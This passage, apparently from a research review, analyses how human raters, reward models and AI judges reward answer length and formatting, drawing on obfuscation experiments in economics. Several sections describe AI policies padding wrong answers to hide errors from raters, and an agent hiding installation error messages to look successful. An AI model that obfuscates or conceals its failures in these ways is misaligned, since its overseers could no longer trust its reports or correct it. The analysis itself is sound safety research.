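With the naive rater, longer answers always win more approval. Total approval, counting right and wrong answers, is 60% at four steps and 92% at twenty, and it keeps rising towards 100%. The Bayesian rater sets a loose limit on length. Her total approval rises from 60% at four steps to 85% at eleven, then drops to zero at twelve. Training against her verdicts would push answers towards eleven steps, where she approves 64% of the wrong ones. She knows this, but 70% of the answers she approves are right, and she requires no more than that.

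If she needed to be only 50% sure, she would approve at any length, because finding no fault never lowers the chance that an answer is right below the 60% she started with. That matches what Perez-Richet and Prady find when the certifier leans towards approval. If she must be 70% sure, she leans towards rejection, and good senders in their model would keep things simple. Here, senders of right answers have no reason to do so, because the rater never sees a fault in a right answer, and they lose nothing by adding steps until they reach twelve.

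Suppose that right answers always have four steps and wrong answers always have twenty. A Bayesian rater who knows this catches every wrong answer by rejecting all the long ones without checking them, which is another example of unravelling. Checking finds only one in five of the faults, so the naive rater, who ignores length, still approves 80% of the wrong answers.

Long wrong answers therefore win approval only if enough right answers are also long. In the ten-step case, the Bayesian rater approves an answer with no visible fault only if right answers reach that length at least 93% as often as wrong answers do. A policy that padded its wrong answers much more than its right ones would soon lose her approval. But she can apply this rule only if she knows how often long and short answers are right, and raters may never learn which of the answers they approved were wrong.

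Suppose the Bayesian rater instead compares a four-step answer with a ten-step one, checks four steps of each and finds no errors. She is certain that the shorter answer is right but only 71% sure of the longer one, so she should choose the shorter. If she chooses the longer one, her vote rewards the policy for hiding errors only if she overlooked how little of that answer she had checked.

The benefit of padding also depends on the all-or-nothing verdict. If the Bayesian rater instead reported her belief as a score, and training rewarded the average score, padding would gain nothing. With ten steps, she would find a fault and give zero 16% of the time and give 71% otherwise, for an average of 60%. With twenty steps, the average would also be 60%. Similarly, before she sees the news, Aghamolla and Smith's manager does not expect the ability to obfuscate to raise the share price, because obfuscation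 benefits her only when the news is bad.

Length would still damage training, because it narrows the score gap between right and wrong answers. At four steps, the average score is 100% for right answers and zero for wrong ones. At twenty steps, it is 65% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones, so a policy that learned to avoid an error would gain only 13 points. Malenko makes a similar point with a version of the approval game in which senders pay to improve their product. The simpler the product is to assess, the stronger their incentive to make it good.

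### Proving too much

The Bayesian rater could protect herself because she knew how the policy behaved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what RLHF produces when the rater sees only part of what happened and has fixed beliefs about the rest. In its examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of what the commands printed.

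Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value that the rater expects after seeing the log. The rater compares logs by their expected value, with some random variation. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore selects the policy that maximises

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(s)\big]$$

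Training on a rater's judgments rewards work that looks good to her. Lang and colleagues study the case where each event always leaves the same trace in the log. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must differ from a truly optimal policy that looks worse in at least one of two ways. It may make the rater overestimate its work more while looking better to her overall, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may make her underestimate its work less but leave her worse off, which they call overjustification.

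In their example of overjustification, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can also try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful installation prints nothing, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text that the user would prefer not to see.

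In the example, NumPy is worth five points to the user and a failed attempt loses one. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and a verbose log takes away one point. The table shows each option's average value beyond having Python alone, and the value two raters would expect from the logs. The suspicious rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, while the trusting rater puts it at 90%.

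| What the agent does | True value | Value to the suspicious rater | Value to the trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The best option is to try the installation with default logging, but neither rater's feedback leads to it. The suspicious rater teaches the agent to produce a long log, and the trusting rater teaches it to do nothing and let her assume it succeeded. With these numbers, the agent's learned behavior switches from one to the other when the rater thinks a silent log has a 30% chance of meaning success.

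Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor ends up better informed, but the meeting would have been more useful if the student had spent only 15 minutes on that work. A chatbot would be overjustifying in much the same way if it showed every line of a correct sum because raters doubt short answers.

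Overjustification and obfuscation can both make answers longer, but they have opposite effects on the rater's judgment. With the verbose log, the suspicious rater's estimate exactly matches the truth. Shortening an overjustified answer would make raters more likely to reject right answers, while shortening an obfuscated one would make them more likely to catch wrong ones. We can't tell which is happening from the average length of a policy's answers or from raters' preference for long ones.

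Deception can also make a record shorter. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation. Even if the user values a hidden failure one point less than a visible one, the agent still does better by hiding it unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Their theorem therefore supports the worry that RLHF rewards good appearances, but not the claim that it does so through length.

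The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the rater who checks four steps at random, because what she sees varies from one reading to the next. In both cases, though, the problem would disappear if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. Lang and colleagues note that the average value she expected would then equal the true average, just as the Bayesian rater's average score stayed at 60%, but they call this case unrealistic. A policy also changes during training, so beliefs that were accurate when the raters started may be out of date once the policy has adapted to the raters.

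Developers could instead try to correct for the rater's beliefs during training. In the NumPy example, they can recover what the user wants from the ratings if they know how the rater interprets a silent log. They can't do this in the example with hidden error messages, because some outcomes leave identical logs and no comparison can distinguish them. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four cases with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four. The corrected version produced the best behaviour in both NumPy cases and in one of the two cases with hidden errors, though they attribute that last success to luck.

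## Experiments and field studies on people and firms that obfuscate

In a real market, it is hard to tell whether a seller wrote long terms to hide something or because the product needed them. Experimenters can remove this doubt by giving senders a fact that is always simple and letting them choose how hard it is to read, as Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) did with sums in *Complex Disclosure*.

### Hiding a number in a sum

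The experiment had 29 sessions at Harvard Business School with 294 people aged 25 or under. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired people at random and made one person in each pair the sender and the other the receiver. It showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10, with every number equally likely. The sender couldn't lie about the number and chose only the length of the report, from one number to twenty. A report of length one showed the secret number. For longer reports, the computer drew whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to it, so a 3 might appear as 7, −9, 4, −2 and 3.

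The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. If she ran out of time, the computer guessed at random. An exact guess earned her about 73 cents, a guess off by one earned 68 cents, and a guess off by nine cost her 36 cents. The sender's pay depended only on the guess, rising from a loss of 36 cents for a guess of 1 to a gain of 73 cents for a guess of 10. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. Everyone played both roles, so receivers knew what senders wanted.

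The unravelling argument predicts that every sender with a number above 1 will show it plainly. In fact, 57% of reports contained more than five numbers, and 38% contained fifteen or more. Senders with low numbers wrote most of the long ones:

| Secret number | Reports with 5 numbers or fewer | Reports with 15 or more | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 61.6% | 3.4 |
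| 5 | 34.4% | 39.0% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 19.8% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 9.4% | 9.6 |

The median guess was right for every secret number, but the errors grew with the length of the report. The average guess was off by 0.23 when the report had five numbers or fewer and by 1.13 when it had fifteen or more. Some of the error did not come from arithmetic, since receivers who saw just one number were still off by 0.24 on average. Perhaps a few misunderstood the game and others wanted to reward senders who admitted to a low number.

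Receivers' wrong guesses on long reports also tended to be too high, as senders wanted. For twenty-number reports, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess averaged 4.1. The time limit explains part of this gap, because receivers ran out of time on about 10% of these reports and a random guess averages 5.5. Without those rounds, the gap shrinks from 0.66 to 0.48.

Receivers who answered in time spent 43 seconds on a twenty-number report, compared with 9 seconds on a single number, so they were not simply giving up. Long reports misled people who were trying to read them, which is closer to obfuscation than to a rater skimming an answer and trusting its appearance.

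By obfuscating, senders whose number was 2 earned 71% more, measured from the lowest possible payoff, than they would have if receivers had always known the number. Senders also got better at obfuscating. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, senders with a 1 lengthened their reports from 14.5 numbers to 16.0, while senders with a 10 shortened theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. Receivers improved too, but their average error on long reports fell only from 1.27 to 1.00. Repeated feedback did not push play towards unravelling, although it had in an earlier experiment by the same economists, where senders could stay silent but could not complicate their reports.

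### Naive or overconfident

Receivers could have guessed too high because they were naive and didn't realise that long reports tend to come from senders with low numbers. They could also have been overconfident, trusting their own addition too much even if they did realise this.

Overconfidence can change a receiver's guess when she adds up a long report and gets 7. Only about 5% of reports with fifteen or more numbers actually added up to 7, and in a separate arithmetic test, people added twenty numbers correctly about 72.5% of the time. If a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers, she should be only 56% sure of her 7, compared with 85% if she had got 2. Given how the experiment paid her, her best guess is then 6. But if she thinks her sums are right 95% of the time, she will be 90% sure of the 7 and guess it.

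Successive versions of *Complex Disclosure*, by Jin and colleagues, explain receivers' mistakes differently. The abstract of the first draft, from June 2018, reported that receivers correctly inferred what complexity implied. The October 2018 revision attributed the success of obfuscation to overconfidence and rejected naivety as an explanation. The 2021 revision and the version published in *Management Science* in 2022 name both as possible causes.

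The main data stayed the same, but the later analysis looked at individuals as well as averages. After the last round, the experimenters asked everyone for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, the true average was 3.6, and the average guess during play had been 4.2. People were too suspicious of long reports in general but too trusting of the ones they saw during play. The October draft took this as evidence against naivety. The 2021 revision counted the people whose answers were too high and classed 12.6% as naive. It also classed 33.8% of the 160 people who took the arithmetic test as overconfident, because they overestimated how many sums they had got right. Receivers who scored higher on either measure overestimated the secret number by more.

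Jin and colleagues then simulated receivers with and without each bias. The middle numbers, 4 to 7, distinguish the explanations best:

| Simulated receivers | Average error on 1 to 3 | Average error on 4 to 7 | Average error on 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| 12.6% naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Overconfident | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| Both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |
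| Actual receivers | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |

Adding overconfidence to the simulation brings it much closer to what people did, while adding naivety barely changes the fit. Overconfidence is therefore the better-supported explanation, although the final abstract lists both. However, participants were not paid for stating their beliefs accurately, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that many more of them may have been naive while playing than their answers suggest.

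The first column is perhaps more important for AI answers. Receivers with neither bias would have overestimated the lowest numbers almost as much as real receivers did. Anyone who misreads a 1 can only guess too high, so difficulty alone helps senders with the lowest numbers. The biases matter more for senders with middle numbers, who would lose by writing long reports if receivers had neither bias.

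Informing receivers may not be enough to protect them. In a further test, 70 people learned how often each secret number led to a long report, then added up more columns of twenty numbers. They still guessed too high, by 0.95 when the secret number was 1 and by 0.82 when it was 2, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 in the game. The sample was too small to show whether the information had helped.

### Vague reports and accidental ones

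A college that ranks tenth may call itself a "top 10" college. The phrase is easy to read but omits the exact rank, so spending longer on it doesn't help. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested this kind of vagueness on 158 people in Munich. Each sender had a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess high. Senders could always stay silent. If they disclosed anything, flexible language let them give any range that contained the number, while precise language required the exact number.

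A sender with a 2 could say that the number was between 2 and 5. A sophisticated receiver would reason that a sender with a higher number would have started the range higher, and so guess 2, while a naive one would guess the midpoint, 3.5. Actual guesses clustered at these two points. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they hardly ever chose the midpoint. Most senders understood that a range could raise naive receivers' guesses, and for every number from 2 upwards the most common message was a range from the true number to 5.

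Precise language stopped senders from giving ranges, but it also reduced how often they disclosed anything, from 75% of the time under flexible language to 51.5%. Silence misleads naive receivers too, because they assume that a silent sender has an average number. Across all senders, precise language reduced the average miss by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The average miss fell significantly for naive receivers, by 0.25, and rose by 0.14 for sophisticated receivers, which was not significant.

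When Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders followed the strategy theory predicts, precise language reduced the average miss by a significant 0.16. They argue that these rounds better represent professional marketers and lawyers. But they adopted the restriction to explain the weak overall result, so this finding is less convincing than one from a test planned in advance. Much of the noise came from 12 rounds, 11 of them under precise language, in which senders with a 5, the best number, said nothing.

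Vagueness worked here even though participants had no arithmetic to do, so this experiment isolates naivety better than the game with sums does. A chatbot can be vague in this way at any length, and even a short answer such as "This is usually safe" may hide the case that matters.

Senders may obfuscate even when receivers are unbiased. In an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen (2020), which Jin and colleagues describe, the sender could make the receiver count red and blue balls to find the larger number. The sender's choice took effect only with some probability, so an obscure message might be an accident. Most senders chose to obfuscate, which is a stable strategy in this game even against receivers who reason correctly about it. Receivers can't tell deliberate obfuscation from accidents, just as they can't tell deliberately long reports from unavoidably long ones in Aghamolla and Smith's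 model. In the game with sums, however, receivers knew that every long report was deliberate.

### Memory modules and annual reports

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied small retailers of computer memory that got most of their customers through Pricewatch, a price search engine. They collected hourly prices from May 2000 to May 2001 and matched them with sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the shops.

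At first, Pricewatch ranked offers by item price alone, so some retailers listed a memory module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then required them to offer ground shipping for no more than $11. One company responded by warning that orders with standard ground shipping had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Other retailers made the advertised price hard to find on their own sites, or honoured it only by telephone. Many listed a poor module with no warranty and a 20% charge for returns, then directed customers to a page of better, more profitable modules.

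Easy comparison made customers very sensitive to price. Ellison and Ellison estimate that raising the price of the cheapest kind of 128MB module by 1% would cut a shop's sales of it by about 25%. But customers didn't compare every price. The firm's two shops sold identical products, yet people buying a medium- or high-quality module tended to choose whichever shop ranked higher for the low-quality one, which they would have had no reason to do if they had known every price.

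The firm's average markups ranged from 8% to 16% across four types of memory, while price sensitivity alone would imply 4% to 6%. Hidden information could explain the difference, but so could the kind of customer that low prices attract. A shop that cuts the price of its worst module attracts mainly bargain hunters, who rarely upgrade, so it has less reason to cut. This would keep markups high even if customers knew every price. Ellison and Ellison also say they don't know how price-sensitive customers would have been without obfuscation, so the study can't show how much of the markup obfuscation caused.

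There is better evidence that some of the inconvenience was deliberate. The cheapest processors on Pricewatch came without a fan attached, although an experienced installer could attach one in under a minute and a beginner might ruin a $200 chip trying. It is hard to think of a technical reason to sell them that way.

Deliberate obscurity is much harder to establish in company reports. The average annual report that American companies file with their regulator grew from roughly 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Jin and colleagues cite. General Electric's report for 2014 was 257 pages long. Longer reports might hide more, but companies may also have had more rules to comply with and more complicated businesses to describe. Readability formulas, including those that Aghamolla and Smith used, can't show whether a company is being deliberately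 obscure, because even a clear account of a difficult pension scheme may contain many long words and sentences.

Jin and colleagues cite a cleaner field test by Blake and colleagues (2017), in which a ticket website stopped showing its fees up front and revealed them only at payment. Customers became more likely to buy more tickets and to pay higher prices. The tickets were no harder to understand than before, so difficult subject matter can't explain the change. But the website delayed the information instead of making it complex, so the study provides little evidence about long text.

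### What carries over to raters

The biggest difference between these experiments and rating AI answers is that senders in the experiments could not lie. A receiver who added correctly always found the secret number, however long the report was. A rater can follow every line of a wrong answer and still not learn the truth, because the error may be a false statement she has no way to check. But a false answer may also contradict itself or something she knows, which gives her a clue that receivers of truthful reports did not have. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often raters would detect errors in AI answers, or even whether they would do better or worse than the receivers did.

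Receivers also had to work through all the padding in the reports, because skipping one number in a sum usually ruins the total. A rater can often skip an introduction or a list of general tips without missing anything she needs, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm done by ordinary wordiness. It is a better model of dense proofs or code, where one overlooked line can change the result.

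In other respects, receivers had an easier task. They earned more for accurate guesses, knew that senders wanted to mislead them, and saw the right answer after every round. Raters often have none of these advantages. However, when Jin and colleagues ran sessions without feedback, the average miss on long reports was about the same, at 1.16, so seeing the right answers may protect raters less than one would hope.

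Overconfidence is the finding that most plausibly carries over, because it requires neither a lying sender nor a naive receiver. The earlier Bayesian rater, who checked four steps of a twenty-step answer, rejected it because finding no fault left her only 65% sure. Now suppose she believes that she catches half of the wrong answers, when she really catches one in five. With 60% of all answers right, her confidence becomes

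$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 75\%$$

That is above the 70% she requires, so she now approves, and 80% of the wrong answers get through. She would need to know how many errors she misses, which an employer could measure by planting known errors among the answers she rates. Reminding her that the policy is often wrong would not help, because she has already allowed for that.

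## Preferences for length and formatting in ratings, reward models and AI judges

When people compare two AI answers to the same question, they usually choose the longer one, though not by a wide margin. Reward models and AI judges, which stand in for people in training and evaluation, have often preferred longer answers more strongly, but some now lean towards shorter ones. A length preference measured in one kind of judge is therefore a poor guide to the others.

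### What people choose

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives perhaps the most direct figure for human raters' length preferences. It audited Human-155k, a pool of human comparisons, and found that the shorter answer won in 40.3% of pairs. The longer answer won in at most 59.7%, because the total includes pairs of equal length.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Some of that gap may come from better models writing longer answers, rather than from voters preferring length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.87 words in HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022.

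*PARIKSHA* (2024) gave people and AI judges the same pairs of answers in several languages. Both slightly preferred the longer answer, people a little more than the AI judges. This preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened, possibly because the longest answers contained gibberish.

A preference of this size could be reasonable. On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, longer replies tend to get more upvotes, which *WorldPM* (2025) attributes to the effort they take. But a model can write 400 words with almost no effort. A reader who learned from forums to trust long replies might trust long AI answers too much, though vote counts can't show whether this happens.

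People also choose the shorter answer often enough that researchers can build tests from those choices. *BiasReducer* (2026) built one such test from Chatbot Arena votes that went against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A reward model that simply favored length or formatting would do badly on it.

Developers may train on only part of the ratings they collect, so the training data may not favor the same length as the full set. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* also tested methods that estimate which comparisons are most useful for training. When one of them, TracIn, kept a tenth of the pool, the shorter answer won 80.6% of the remaining pairs, compared with 39.9% in a random tenth. Neither selection changed the raters' choices, but a reward model trained on TracIn's selection could learn to prefer shorter answers even though the ratings overall favored longer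 ones.

### Lists, bold type and jargon

In Zhang and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, preferred answers contained more bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and more often had an affirmative tone. People showed no similar preference for emojis or links. These are patterns in natural answers, and well-organised answers may also be better in other ways.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effects of individual features, such as length, list formatting and jargon. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, with the majority choice counting as the result. They strongly preferred lists, about as much as the reward models in the same study did.

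Human raters were much less likely than reward models to prefer answers with jargon or vagueness. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise helping blood pressure and body weight became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The change did little except make the wording denser, so the raters' preference suggests that people do not reward an answer just for being hard to read. However, they saw a clear version next to the dense one, and the example contained no error that the jargon could hide.

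The pairs for length are less well controlled. The short version of another answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol. Anyone who preferred the long version might have wanted the extra information.

There is less evidence about headings. Zhang and colleagues did not study them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared plain prose with markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type, but did not test headings separately. Two people who judged 30 of those pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. This preference is far weaker than the one for lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, but two people are too few to show how much the public likes formatting.

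### How reward models came to favour length

A reward model can turn a slight preference for longer answers in its training data into a strong one. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, where the preferred answers are on average less than three words longer than the rejected ones. When the model scored 4,000 new answers, its scores rose strongly with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work in which the full RLHF process greatly amplified a slight length skew in preference data.

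Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can give a reward model a preference for certain formatting. When they removed every comparison containing a list from a training set, the resulting model chose the list version of an answer 51% of the time, which is close to indifference. Adding comparisons in which the answer with a list always won raised this to 77.5%, though they made up only 0.7% of the data. A similar amount of data favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The model that preferred bold 57.5% of the time had been trained on comparisons without any bold type, so removing a feature from the preference data evidently does not guarantee a neutral reward model.

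The researchers also tested six existing models that score or rank answers. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, made copies without it, and counted how often the models preferred the originals. Five of the six preferred answers with bold type between 77.5% and 99.25% of the time. For emojis, the range across all six was 15% to 97.25%, so such models don't all share a single formatting preference.

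In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, four newer reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. All four were trained on the same collection of preference data. In that collection, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time, while an answer with jargon beat one without jargon only 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human, but the collection combines several datasets, and some of the labels may have come from models. Whatever the source of the labels, the reward models favored jargon much more strongly than its 54.4% win rate in the collection would justify.

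### Reward models that penalise length

Many developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked five reward models, including the one that ranked first on RewardBench2, a standard test of such models.

The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tried each problem up to 100 times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer per problem. The right answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each right answer to be at least two or three times longer, with more explanation and context but the same result. These verbose versions averaged 477 words.

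Each reward model scored the wrong answer against the concise right answer, then against the verbose right answer. Accuracy is how often the right answer got the higher score. If length made no difference, accuracy would be the same in both tests.

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that does not require retraining. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged these lists for the verbose right answers, did the same for the concise ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. After scaling to length one, the result is a direction, $p$, that roughly represents verbosity. The correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction:

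$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the list had two entries, 3 and 4, and verbosity affected only the first, the corrected list would be 0 and 4. The model then computes its score from the corrected list as usual.

| Reward model | Concise right answer: before | After correction | Verbose right answer: before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
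| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the classic bias towards longer answers. It could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7% in the other test came from scoring the longer text higher, which happened to be right. The correction removed that advantage and reduced its accuracy to roughly chance.

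The four newer models did worse when the right answer was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer 19% of the time when the right one was concise and 44% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers, who had curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity. The correction closed much of the gap for three of the models, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

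Some of the penalty might be deserved, because the small model that wrote the long versions may have added confusing or mistaken remarks before reaching the right result, and a good reward model should mark these down. A test in which people wrote the verbose answers, or checked every line, would help rule this out.

The newer models' scores still rose with length on RewardBench2, which covers a much broader range of prompts. Their correlations with length were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to many different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts that call for longer answers and are also easier to answer well.

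A policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so correlations within a prompt matter more for training. Fein and colleagues also measured these by scoring 64 answers to each of 512 everyday prompts. The average correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 for the newer models and was 0.17 for DeBERTa. The correction brought all five closer to zero.

Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems it had not seen. The correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. Length therefore seems to have had little effect on which answers the newer models chose, at least among answers that nobody had deliberately padded.

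Earlier research found that reward models favour longer answers. This still holds for models such as DeBERTa, but it may not hold for new ones. All five reward models are openly available, and the developers of commercial chatbots may use ones that behave quite differently.

### AI judges disagree about length

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4, then the standard AI judge, almost always chose the longer of two answers from the same model when the difference in length was large enough. The paper noted that this need not be a bias, because the longer answers might have been better.

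A year later, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences for length and formatting were typically stronger than people's. In their tests of matched answers, GPT-4 Turbo chose the answer with bold type 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75% of the time. In data from AlpacaEval, a test that uses GPT-4 as its judge, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239. The gap was much smaller in UltraFeedback, another dataset judged by GPT-4, where the averages were 198 and 175 words. GPT-4 had scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately for that dataset, which may have kept its ratings focused on content.

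Soumik compared five more recent judges, all from 2024 or 2025. For the length test, a language model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and expanded answers a tie. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The formatting score is calculated the same way, with the markdown answer in place of the longer one.

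| AI judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges favoured padding, one was nearly neutral and one, Claude, leaned towards brevity. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence of a real preference for short answers. The evidence that Claude differs from Llama and Gemini Pro is much stronger.

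Soumik also used 25 pairs in which a program had cut a full answer down to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually preferred the full answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. Claude and GPT-4o can therefore favour useful length without favouring padding, whereas the other three favoured both.

The judges agreed more about formatting, and four of the five strongly preferred markdown. On the 30 pairs that people also judged, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this preference in several cases, but none of the methods Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every judge.

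Averaging across AI judges would therefore hide the most useful result. A developer who replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude as the judge could remove or even reverse the incentive to pad answers, while leaving the incentive to format them almost unchanged.

### How much of the preference is a bias

Hu and colleagues' division of an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass is an attempt to separate a bias towards length from a reasonable preference for fuller answers. For an instruction $x$, an answer $z$ and an evaluator $e$, they assume that perceived quality follows

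$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

where $D_e$ is desirability and $H_e$ is information mass. They tested this by changing one part while holding the other roughly steady.

To change desirability, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers that were illogical, offensive or full of broad, unrelated details. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and it usually preferred its ordinary ones to these, even though the information mass was similar. They then asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers without asking for any change in quality. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones.

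Finally, they combined the two in a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. On AlpacaEval, the prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16%. GPT-3.5's win rate against the same answers rose from 15.47% to 29.89%.

On this account, much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for content, and padding that adds no content should not help. That fits GPT-4 in Hu and colleagues' tests, but not the three judges in Soumik's comparison that preferred answers expanded without new facts. The preference for content isn't necessarily warranted either, since false details can add to information mass as well as true ones. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 no new facts, yet its win rate nearly doubled. The prompt may have drawn out knowledge that GPT-3.5 would otherwise have left out, or it may have produced more claims that the judge did not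 check.

Desirability, which Hu and colleagues define as the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer, has a similar problem. If an evaluator overlooks an error, the wrong answer gets the same credit as a right one. They also assume that desirability does not depend on length, but it would if long answers made errors harder to find. Obfuscation would then raise the desirability of wrong answers, which would look the same in the formula as an improvement in quality. The decomposition shows that word count is too crude a measure of bias, but it does not measure how much of the preference is mistaken.

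### The same win rate with and without hidden errors

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers, each with one short answer and one long one. In half of the pairs both answers are right, and in the other half both are wrong. If raters find an error in only one answer, they always choose the other. If they find errors in both or in neither, they choose at random unless they prefer longer answers.

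As before, $d_{\text{short}}$ and $d_{\text{long}}$ are the error detection rates. Suppose that finding one error has no effect on finding the other. For raters with no taste for length, the longer of two wrong answers wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{short}} - d_{\text{long}})$$

If raters find 70% of the errors in short answers and 30% of those in long ones, the longer answer wins 70% of the time when it is wrong. When it is right, there are no errors for raters to miss, so it wins 50% of the time. Overall, the longer answer wins 60% of the time.

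Now suppose that length doesn't affect error detection, but raters like long answers enough to choose them 60% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The overall figure is again 60%, close to the rate in Human-155k.

| Raters | Errors found in short and long answers | Longer answer wins when both are right | When both are wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like length, find errors equally well | 50% and 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
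| Indifferent to length, miss errors in long answers | 70% and 30% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Dislike length, miss errors in long answers | 70% and 30% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

In the last row, raters dislike reading long answers enough to choose them ten percentage points less often in both kinds of pair. An auditor would find no preference for length, although the longer answers hide errors just as well as in the row above. An auditor therefore can't tell from a neutral or a high win rate alone whether obfuscation is occurring.

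More votes would make the 60% or the 50% more precise but wouldn't show which row it came from. Knowing which answers were right would help more. Fein and colleagues had that information, but they lengthened only the right answers. Their experiment shows that verbosity can make a reward model undervalue a right answer, but it didn't test whether verbosity can make one overlook an error.

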